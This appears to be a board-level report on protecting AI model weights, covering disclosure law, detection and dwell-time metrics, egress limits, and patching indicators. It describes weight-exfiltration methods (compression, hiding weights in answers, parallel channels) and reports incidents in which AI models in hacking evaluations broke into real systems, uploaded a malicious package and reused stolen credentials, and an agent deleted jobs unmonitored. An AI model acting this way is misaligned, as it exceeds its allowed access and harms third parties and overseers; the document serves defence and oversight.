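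The theft of a complete current model would very probably be material, while the theft of a retired one might not be. Materiality is harder to judge when logs record 300 gigabytes leaving a cluster and nobody can establish what they contained. A board can limit disputes by deciding in advance that any confirmed loss of a current model's weights counts as material unless the directors record why it does not. It can then rehearse the decision and measure the hours between the first confirmed evidence and a ruling on disclosure. A delay of several weeks would suggest that the company cannot tell what has left its network.

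### Incident duties in California, New York and the European Union

Securities law protects investors, so it addresses a theft that endangers the public only to the extent that the theft also affects the company. American AI laws largely leave this gap open.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. It also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model in January and used it in June for an attack that killed hospital patients, the duty to report would arise in June at the earliest, and only once the developer learned that its stolen model was involved.

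The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, so it also appears not to cover a theft that causes no injury. The act takes effect in January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

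The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights, to the AI Office within five days. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

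| Regime | Does theft alone trigger a report? | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Yes, if material to investors | Four business days after finding it material | The public |
| California, SB 53 | No, death or injury must follow | 15 days after discovery | State emergency office |
| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently not | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Five days after learning of it | EU AI Office |

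If an unlisted American developer that had not signed the code lost its best model, therefore, none of the four would require it to tell anyone until somebody was hurt.

SB 53 is more useful for the problem that the SolarWinds case exposed. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, except for statements made in good faith. It also requires them to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer who believes that access to the weights is far looser than the published framework describes may therefore have a way to reach the board without going through the head of security. Directors should read the reports themselves and ask how long each one took to reach them. A count of zero may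 only mean that employees do not trust the channel.

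## Incident records on the time taken to detect and stop intruders

Most disclosure deadlines start only once a company has discovered a theft, and discovery can take months. Firms that investigate break-ins record how long intruders went unnoticed, and a board can compare its company's figures with these records. The records leave out intrusions that nobody found, which could easily include a skilled theft of model weights.

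### Dwell time, time to detect and time to contain

Suppose an intruder enters a developer's network with a stolen password and copies the weights of its best model.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | The intruder logs in |
| 20 March, 22:00 | The intruder starts sending out the weights |
| 21 March, 02:00 | The copy is complete |
| 5 April, 10:00 | An analyst discovers the intrusion |
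| 5 April, 11:30 | Staff shut down the intruder's last account |

Dwell time runs from an intruder's entry to the intruder's discovery, which was 35 days in this case. Time to contain runs from discovery to the end of the intruder's access, which was 90 minutes. Time to detect runs from a particular hostile act to its discovery. For weights, the most important act is the start of copying, which went unnoticed for 15 and a half days.

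The head of security could truthfully tell the board that the team responded within 90 minutes, even though the thief had by then held the complete model for more than two weeks. Time to detect can also mislead if a company measures it from the first alert instead of from the hostile act. The metric then reflects only how quickly staff read their alerts, and it omits any hostile act that triggers no alert.

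The choice of average also matters. Suppose a company discovers nine intrusions, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 14, 20, 30, 90 and 400 days. The median is 14 days, while the mean is about 64 days because of the longest intrusion. If that intrusion had lasted 800 days, the mean would be 108 days and the median would still be 14. A board should see the longest times as well as the median, because a single theft of weights is enough to do the damage and a patient spy's intrusion is likely to be among the longest.

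### The Mandiant figures

The best-known record comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that its staff spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* puts the 2015 median at 146 days.

| Who first told the victim | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
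|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

longform.social reports a median dwell time of nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. Better monitoring would not necessarily shorten dwell time by 16 days, because staff may be finding the intrusions that are easier to detect, leaving outsiders to find the stealthier ones later.

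Mandiant has offered two explanations for the rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14. The report attributes it to the number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both types had a median dwell time of 122 days. *M-Trends 2026*, the company's own summary (Kutscher, 2026), instead suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences. A single median for all cases cannot show whether the mix of intruders changed or the same kind of intruder became harder to catch.

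### Why the median fell

The mix of cases also helps explain the long fall in median dwell time since 2015. Ransomware gangs announce their attacks, so they decide when their dwell time ends. Suppose investigators find nine spies after 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 180 days. The median is 100 days. If they also handle eight ransomware attacks that each lasted five days, the median of all 17 cases is 20 days, even though they found the spies no sooner.

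The spread of ransomware, whose operators announce themselves to victims, probably explains much of the fall in detection times, but not all of it. Ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, according to longform.social, and companies seem to be finding more intruders themselves. Other criminals also contact their victims. If attackers notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, ransomware accounts for about six percentage points of the 14% of victims who heard from their attacker. Gangs that steal data and threaten to publish it probably account for most of the rest.

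A developer worried about its weights should therefore compare itself with the 122-day median for espionage. Even that median understates how long spies go undetected, because it includes only intrusions that someone discovered. If spies broke into 100 companies and investigators eventually found 60 of the intrusions, with a median dwell time of 122 days, only 30 of the 100 intrusions would have been discovered within 122 days. The true share discovered in that time is unknown because nobody can count the intrusions that remain hidden.

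Better detection can raise both the median dwell time and the number of recorded breaches, because new monitoring may uncover an intruder who has been there for 400 days. If a board treats every rise in dwell time as bad news, its security team has a reason not to look for old intrusions.

Old intrusions are also hard to measure. Mandiant found that cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders a way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so in an average BRICKSTORM case they would discover the intruder with no records of the first ten months. They might not know when the intruder entered or what data left the network. Kutscher explains that intruders place such programs on virtual private network (VPN) gateways and similar equipment, which often cannot run the software that companies use to detect attacks. State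 intruders who stay for a year have time to copy almost any file, which is the immediate problem for model weights.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the outbound rate in bits per second. File sizes are given in bytes of eight bits each, so a two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits.

| Outbound rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
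| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

At the fastest of these rates, detection time is almost useless as an indicator. A team that takes nine days to find an intruder could become 100 times faster and still need more than two hours, by which time the intruder could have copied the model four times. At one megabit a second, less than 5% of the model would have left after nine days, and finding the intruder in four days instead would substantially reduce how much they could take.

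An egress limit, which caps the total data leaving a system, can therefore make detection time a meaningful indicator if it is low enough that copying takes longer than detection and containment combined. Copying a two-terabyte file takes more than 14 days if the limit is below about 13 megabits a second, more than 122 days below 1.5, and more than 393 days below about 0.5. Dwell time includes the period before copying starts, so these limits are stricter than necessary if the thief spends weeks looking for the weights. However, half of all intruders go undetected for longer than the median dwell time, so a limit based on the median would still give many of them enough time.

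Egress limits are attractive mainly because they don't depend on how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The guarantee applies only to the exits the limit covers, so a limit on network traffic wouldn't stop a technician from carrying out a drive full of weights.

A limit on outbound data is harder to set for a public service, which has to send answers to customers. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That averages about 280 megabits a second, enough to carry a two-terabyte model in 16 hours. A thief could not use the whole connection without disrupting the service, but a limit based only on customer demand can still be too loose. A cluster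 used only for training has no customer traffic, so its limit can be much lower.

Two proposals would make limits on public services more effective. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends compressing answers before sending them, because text generally shrinks more than weights do. For the most capable models, it also proposes sending only very short answers, which a weaker model would expand into full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a server match an incoming request. This would prevent a server from sending data unprompted, but a thief with customer accounts could still request messages that carried pieces of the weights.

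### Compression and several channels

A thief can compress the model file before copying it. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model about 16 times, then retrained it briefly to repair the damage. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A company has to keep its model in a form that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a slow and expensive repair after the theft.

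Over a channel limited to one megabit a second, 16-fold compression cuts the time needed to copy a two-terabyte file from 185 days to less than 12. Using four such channels at once would cut it to less than three days. The channels could be in different data centres, each with its own copy of the weights and its own rate limit. Opening a new site therefore gives a thief who can reach it another channel, even if its limit is as strict as those elsewhere.

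The compression results are weaker for models larger than the small one, which had 1.5 billion weights. A model with seven billion weights, which got much less retraining, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% on the same test at a milder compression. Brown and colleagues suggest that up to 100-fold compression may be possible for large models, but their evidence is mainly that the compressed weights stay numerically close to the originals. They did not fully test what those larger models could still do after compression.

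Developers may also have done part of the possible compression already. The experiment compressed the weights from two bytes each to about one bit. A file like Kimi K3's, at a little over half a byte per weight, would shrink only about fourfold if compressed to the same level. A sensible board paper would show the copying time for the stored file and for a version one quarter or one sixteenth of its size.

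Brown and colleagues also modeled the chance that a thief finishes copying the weights before being caught. They assumed that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, so the thief's chance of finishing a copy that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. In their example, the thief steals a 3.6-terabyte model by hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary answers from a service that sends text and images. Under their assumptions, copying takes about 118 days without compression and 3.7 days with 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. The table applies their formula to several detection times, and the first row matches their own assumption of a 0.1% chance of detection per day.

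| Time by which the defender notices half of all thefts | Thief's chance of success, uncompressed | Thief's chance of success, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 693 days | 89% | Over 99% |
| 122 days | 51% | 98% |
| 14 days | 0.3% | 83% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 8% |

If a developer notices half of all thefts within 14 days, accounting for compression changes its apparent position from safe to very exposed. The accuracy of the percentages depends on the assumption that the chance of noticing a theft is the same every day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who sends more data may be easier to notice, which would reduce the advantage of hurrying.

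### The vendor-key incident

An April 2026 case at Anthropic shows how much the intervals can differ. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send queries to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

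The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, ended the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data, and nobody broke into the company's core networks.

If "several weeks" means three, the 90-minute response took up 0.3% of the time the route was open. Halving it to 45 minutes would have made almost no difference to the contractors' access, whereas finding the route a week earlier would have cut that access by a third. The company handled the last 90 minutes well, but a board that saw only the time to contain would have concluded that it handled the whole incident very well.

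A press report may describe the same episode. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 22 April that members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The month, the model and the access through a vendor match, but the reported method of entry differs.

The incident is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because an API key lets its holder query a model while the weights stay on the server. The incident is better evidence about detection at suppliers, where Anthropic's own monitoring did not raise the alarm. A developer cannot count on a tip about stolen weights, because an intelligence agency that stole them would use them in secret.

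### The evaluation incidents

The three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests show a similar gap. Each model was supposed to attack a fictional target in a sealed environment, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the environment, built by an outside partner, had an internet connection that neither company knew about.

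Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified its partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months before the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automated checks removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic or the victims noticed anything. That was very fast detection but still too slow, because 15 real systems had already installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to break into a security company.

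The three-month figure was soon out of date. In August, while collecting records for the evaluator METR, Anthropic found test transcripts that its first search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic (2026) reports that this search found no other case as serious. The longest known detection time had more than doubled between July and August without any new incident, and an average calculated in July would have left out the longest case.

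Individual test runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm within an hour or two could have stopped most of the activity. Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for this kind of traffic. Anthropic has since added a monitor that can block such actions as they happen.

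None of these tests had access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so they did not put its weights at risk. They are relevant because the mistake was an outbound connection that nobody had recorded. An egress limit gives no protection on a connection that the company does not know exists. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. Developers should ask the same questions about every cluster that holds weights.

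OpenAI's experience shows that detecting a problem early does not ensure that it is stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May. The evaluation continued after an alert in June, and the models went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's containment time would be weeks if measured from the first sighting, but could be hours if measured from when someone understood how serious the problem was. Measuring from the first sighting is better because it includes any delay in acting on a warning.

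Minor warnings can quickly become serious. Mandiant found that the median time for a criminal group that has broken in to pass its access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A company that leaves low-priority alerts until the next working day therefore gives intruders time to act before anyone investigates.

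### Indicators for a board

**The share of incidents found internally** is easy to calculate, and Mandiant's 52% provides a benchmark, but the category is too broad. Anthropic's published incidents from 2026 illustrate this. Besides the vendor-key case and the four evaluation incidents, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an unmonitored AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Five of the six incidents count as found internally. That 83% looks excellent, but no routine alarm detected any of the five. Staff found four by searching old records after another company's disclosure, and learned of the agent only because it had deleted a large number of jobs.

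These six incidents are not a fair sample, since an incident that an alarm stops early may leave little to publish. A developer with a full list of its own incidents should divide them into those found by routine monitoring, by a special search, through visible damage and by outsiders. Routine monitoring matters most for weights, because copying a file does no visible damage. The board should see the number of incidents as well as the share found each way, since one incident out of five changes a share by 20 percentage points.

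**Detection time in planted tests** avoids missing data, because the company knows how many simulated attacks took place. The security team sends a dummy file of random data out of a cluster that holds weights, without warning the people who monitor the cluster, and records how long they take to notice. Full red-team exercises test much more, but a simple transfer is easy enough to repeat every week.

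Suppose staff notice 13 of 20 planted transfers within four hours, three more within two days, and the other four never. The median detection time is under four hours, but a thief would have succeeded at least one time in five. The company should therefore report the share of tests in which staff noticed and stopped the transfer before a full copy could have left. Even a perfect score needs some caution, since a team that misses 14% of thefts on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

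A single indicator can compare the time a thief needs to copy the weights with the time staff take in tests to detect and stop a transfer. Suppose a two-terabyte model could be compressed to half a terabyte, and its cluster has an egress limit of 10 megabits a second. Copying would take 111 hours. If staff notice nine out of ten planted transfers within 36 hours and need two more hours to cut off access, the response takes 38 hours and the ratio of copying time to response time is about 2.9. If the company then puts the same model in two more data centres with the same limit, a thief who can reach all three sites needs only 37 hours, and the ratio falls just below one. The weights are now much easier to steal, even though staff respond as quickly as before. One is a natural red threshold, because below it a thief could finish copying before staff stopped the transfer.

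**The share of weight-holding systems with working logs** determines how far the board can trust the other figures. The list of systems should come from the register of weight copies and include the network equipment and virtualisation software around them, where Mandiant found that intruders hide. A careful intruder will look for systems without working logs, so even a score of 97% may not be enough.

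A log counts as working only if a test event sent from the system reaches the central store, even if its setting reads "on". The Next Web reports that a flag at Anthropic that switched off biological-weapons filters for contractors also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. The fault lasted eleven months, during which a count of alerts from that traffic would have stayed at zero. In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic believes that the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

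Copying time can also set the alarm threshold for missing logs. If a thief could remove a full copy of the model in 37 hours, a gap of that length in a system's logs could hide the entire theft, so the alarm has to come much sooner. With no egress limit and a connection of 10 gigabits a second, staff would have less than 27 minutes. The company should also keep these logs for well over 393 days, the average length of a BRICKSTORM intrusion. Two years would be a reasonable minimum, since many intrusions last longer than the average.

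## Vulnerability records and the speed of patching in AI infrastructure

Intruders most often get in through a flaw in software that the victim runs. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of its yearly breach study, attackers started 31% of breaches by exploiting a flaw and 13% by abusing credentials. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) puts the share for exploits at 32%, and exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years running. Insurers' data also link slow patching to claims. Most counts of open flaws are a poor guide to the risk of theft, although security teams routinely keep them and they are easy to present to a board.

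### CVE, CVSS, EPSS and the exploited list

A newly reported flaw normally gets a CVE number (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), such as CVE-2024-0132. The number only identifies the flaw. Three other systems help staff judge how urgent it is:

- **CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on traits such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage it allows. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical.
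- **EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates it daily from data such as the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether attack code is public.
- **KEV**, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used.

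These published ratings do not depend on where a company runs the software, so a flaw rated 9.8 has the same score on the canteen's ordering system as on a server that holds model weights.

The records also have gaps. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security, a company that works on EPSS, counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that appeared in public advisories but had no entry in the central CVE list, so tools that read only that list could not report them. CISA's list of exploited flaws had about 1,480 entries at the end of 2025, whereas *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cites evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month. The two figures use different standards of evidence, but a flaw's absence from the CISA list is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

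### Why a count of critical flaws ranks risk poorly

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well severity scores identify the flaws that attackers go on to use. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. They then assumed a security team had time to examine 5% of the remaining flaws, and counted how many of the flaws CISA added to its list over the next 180 days were in the team's selection.

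| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by choosing the highest CVSS scores | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by choosing the highest EPSS scores | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

Picking 5% of the 2025 flaws at random would have caught two of the 40 on average, so severity was only slightly better than chance. This is partly because of ties. In 2025, 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, and the team had room for fewer than half of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date, which decided 87% of the places on the CVSS list. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine. In the 2026 sample, breaking ties differently could have put the CVSS result anywhere from one to five, so its narrow win over EPSS means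 little.

Only about one in a thousand of these flaws was added to the list of exploited flaws during the test, so a team could patch 100 critical flaws in a month without patching any that an attacker would have used.

A count of critical vulnerabilities can fall even as exploitation becomes much more likely. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a severity score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By day 30, the US vulnerability database had added its own severity score of 8.8, which the study used in place of the earlier score from another source. A dashboard using the same rule would have counted one fewer critical vulnerability. By then, the EPSS probability had risen to 64%, and CISA listed the flaw in March 2026.

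EPSS was the better guide in 2025, but it gives poor early warning. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) found in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they examined had ever passed an EPSS probability of 50% before CISA listed them. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement in the version released in June 2026, but neither study tested that version.

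AI developers have a further reason to be cautious about the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Its third version drew on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Criminals who attack thousands of companies leave many such records, but an intelligence agency that uses a flaw once, against one developer, leaves almost none.

### Patch latency and time to exploitation

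Companies got slower at patching in 2025. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. The median organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a much shorter time, a median of nine days from detection to closure, unchanged from before. It uses data that the security company Qualys supplied for the same study. Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon's 43-day figure measures the time until the flaw is fully resolved. A company that fixes 90 machines in nine days and the last ten in 43 could truthfully report either number. An intruder needs only one unpatched machine, so the time to the last fix is the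 better measure for protecting weights.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws at 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5. *Ties at the Top* counts 132 flaws from 2025 that CISA listed within 210 days of publication, of which 70 were listed within a week and 92 within 30 days. A company that allows itself 30 days for every patch would be too late for about 70% of these flaws, and the first attacks come before the listing date.

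Mandiant measures time to exploitation from the release of a fix, and Kutscher puts the mean at an estimated minus seven days. The mean can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 3, 5, 7 and 10 days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days, although four of the five victims could have patched in time. Boards should ask for the distribution, because flaws exploited before a patch need different defences from those exploited afterwards. Faster patching helps with the four later attacks but not with the first, which uses a zero-day. Google's researchers tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

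### The arithmetic of a backlog

In a steady state, the average number of open flaws equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each stays open, a relation known as Little's law. If 40 flaws arrive each month and staff take half a month on average to close each one, about 20 are open at any time.

Two companies can both have a backlog of 20 vulnerabilities even though one patches much faster than the other. One might receive 40 flaws a month and close each in 15 days, while the other receives ten a month and takes two months to close each.

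If arrivals triple to 120 a month and the team can fix at most 50, the backlog grows by 70 every month.

| Time since arrivals tripled | Open flaws | Wait for a new flaw, if staff fix the oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | About 15 days |
| One month | 90 | 54 days |
| Three months | 230 | 138 days |
| Six months | 440 | 264 days |

To return to 20 open flaws, the team would need to close 120 a month and take only five days over each.

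The average time to close can hide a growing backlog. If staff work on the newest flaws first, they can close 50 a month in about 15 days each and report the same average every month, because the flaws they never reach are not counted in it. Something similar happened across Qualys's customers, where Abbasi reports that closure time held at nine days while the number of cases (one flaw on one machine) linked to CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Qualys sells automated patching and uses the data to argue for it, but this does not change the arithmetic.

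A developer can avoid long delays for the vulnerabilities that matter most by fixing them first. If 12 of the 120 new vulnerabilities each month affect systems that lead to the weights, a team that can fix 50 a month has ample capacity for those 12. If the team closed each of them in five days, two would be open on average, even while the rest of the backlog grew.

### What AI-found flaws changed in 2026

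The tripling in that example is close to what some software makers went through in spring 2026. New CVE records were already rising, from about 138 a day in the last nine and a half months of 2025 to 181 a day in the first quarter of 2026, calculated from the totals in *Ties at the Top*. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model under Project Glasswing so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

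Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, counted published high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Epoch AI still found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also risen, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

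A team installing patches this month has the same work whether a better model or a bigger budget produced the extra flaw reports, but the cause matters for planning. If money was the main cause, reports could fall when the credits run out, or rise again as capable models become cheaper.

Epoch AI was much more confident about exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index of about 15 tests, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and its successor Mythos 5 was modestly better. More discovery and better exploitation leave defenders with more flaws to deal with and less time for each. An attacker can see from a published patch which lines of code changed, and therefore roughly where the flaw was, but turning that hint into an attack used to take skills that few people had. Epoch AI concluded that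 wide access to such models would require defenders to patch much faster. Criminals have started using AI to develop exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

Patching has lagged far behind discovery. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames such backlogs for the closure of two vulnerability-reporting programmes, including curl's. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public ledger, about five months into Glasswing, with its claimed total of 26,153 findings. The ledger listed only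 2,736 findings and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard put the number fixed at 421, still under 2% of the claimed total. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the figures are Anthropic's.

More than 23,000 findings were therefore missing from public vulnerability records. Some are probably false or trivial, and human reviewers had not checked most of them. The real ones would not appear on a customer's dashboard, because vulnerability scanners check only for published flaws. Anthropic has noted that the open-source projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure, so its board could ask how many unpublished findings affect software that an attacker could use to reach the weights, and whether staff have protected the company's own copies without waiting for the maintainers. The full list would also be valuable to an intruder.

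The count of serious flaws also depends on who rates them. Among findings in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A company that switched from human to AI ratings could therefore see its count of serious flaws rise by almost 80% with no change in its software.

AI can also raise repair capacity. In three weeks, companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned. Assuming that capacity is fixed is therefore pessimistic for a developer's own programs, but more realistic for drivers and firmware, where the developer has to wait for the manufacturer and then interrupt its own machines. Verizon's latest figures, in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), do not reflect any of this because they cover incidents only up to 31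 October 2025.

### Flaws in the software that runs AI models

Five layers of software sit close to the weights, and each is awkward to patch for its own reasons.

| Layer | What it does | What a flaw can give an intruder | What delays a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU drivers | Let programs use the AI chips | Control of the machine | Staff have to stop the machine's work, and a new driver can upset a long training run |
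| Container tools | Keep programs on a shared machine apart while giving them the chips | A way out of one program into the whole machine | The cloud provider may control the machine |
| Cluster schedulers | Send jobs to thousands of machines | The power to run code wherever the weights are | A restart can disturb every job |
| Model-serving software | Loads the weights and answers queries | A route from a customer's request to the weights in memory | The service has to stay up, and a new version may change the answers |
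| Firmware | Starts and controls the hardware | Access that can survive a full reinstallation | The server's maker has to adapt and release the update |

A system can remain vulnerable after it is patched, as happened with NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw found by the security company Wiz. It could give a malicious container, a packaged program that should have access only to its own files, access to the machine's whole file system. On a shared machine, that could include another team's or customer's model. Researchers then found that the fix was incomplete, and in February 2025 NVIDIA assigned the remaining flaw a separate number, CVE-2025-23359. A company that had installed the first fix everywhere would have had a dashboard showing the flaw as patched for more than four months while its toolkit was still exploitable.

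In July 2025 Wiz published another container escape in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which needed only a three-line container file. The toolkit ran a helper program with full rights over the machine, and an attacker could use a setting in the container to make that program load hostile code. The flaw's CVSS score was 9.0, below the 9.8 cut-off for the top 5% of 2025's flaws, so a team that dealt only with that top 5% would have missed it.

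Ray, an open-source system for spreading work across many machines, is a harder case because there was no patch to install. Anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's control page could run a job on the cluster without a password. Researchers reported this as CVE-2023-48022 in late 2023, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, since it instructed users to run Ray only inside a trusted network. The public record listed the CVE as "disputed", and many scanners did not report it.

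In March 2024 the security company Oligo revealed that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, before the CVE number existed. They had reached passwords, cloud accounts and, in some cases, AI models. Anyscale's position was reasonable as a description of how to use Ray safely, but the victims were still exposed. Patch latency could not measure that exposure because it is counted from the release of a fix. A simple test, trying to submit a harmless job from a machine that should have no access, would have found the problem.

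Severity scores can also mislead when an attack combines several flaws. In August 2025 Wiz described three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private area of memory. An attacker could send that name back to the server to read and write the memory, and eventually take full control of the server without logging in. The flaws scored 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9, all below the critical range, so a count of open critical flaws would not have included them. Such attacks are likely to become more common, since two Glasswing partners reported that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into serious attacks.

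Vulnerability catalogues don't cover code that an AI developer writes for its own use, because companies rarely request CVE numbers for software that nobody else runs. This gap is large at a company whose own models write much of its code.

### An indicator for flaws on the way to the weights

A more useful figure for the board is the number of exploited or reachable flaws left unfixed past a deadline on paths to the weights. A path is any chain of machines, accounts and programs through which someone outside the company, or someone using an ordinary employee's laptop, could reach a copy of the weights. The company maps these paths by starting from its register of weight copies and working outwards. A flaw is reachable if testers can get to it along one of these paths, whatever its severity and whether or not it has a CVE number.

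| Type of flaw on a path | Deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting it anywhere | 3 days | More than half of the exploited flaws in *Ties at the Top* were on CISA's list within a week |
| Reachable, with no known exploitation | 14 days | A policy choice, well inside the 30 days that would have been too late for most |
| Either type, with no fix available | The same | Staff can disconnect the system or block access to the flaw |

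Patching time should be counted from when the flaw becomes public or the company's own staff find it, whichever comes first. Counting from the first scan would reward a company for scanning rarely. The count should stop only when a test on every affected machine shows that the attack fails, because a check of version numbers would have passed the incomplete NVIDIA fix.

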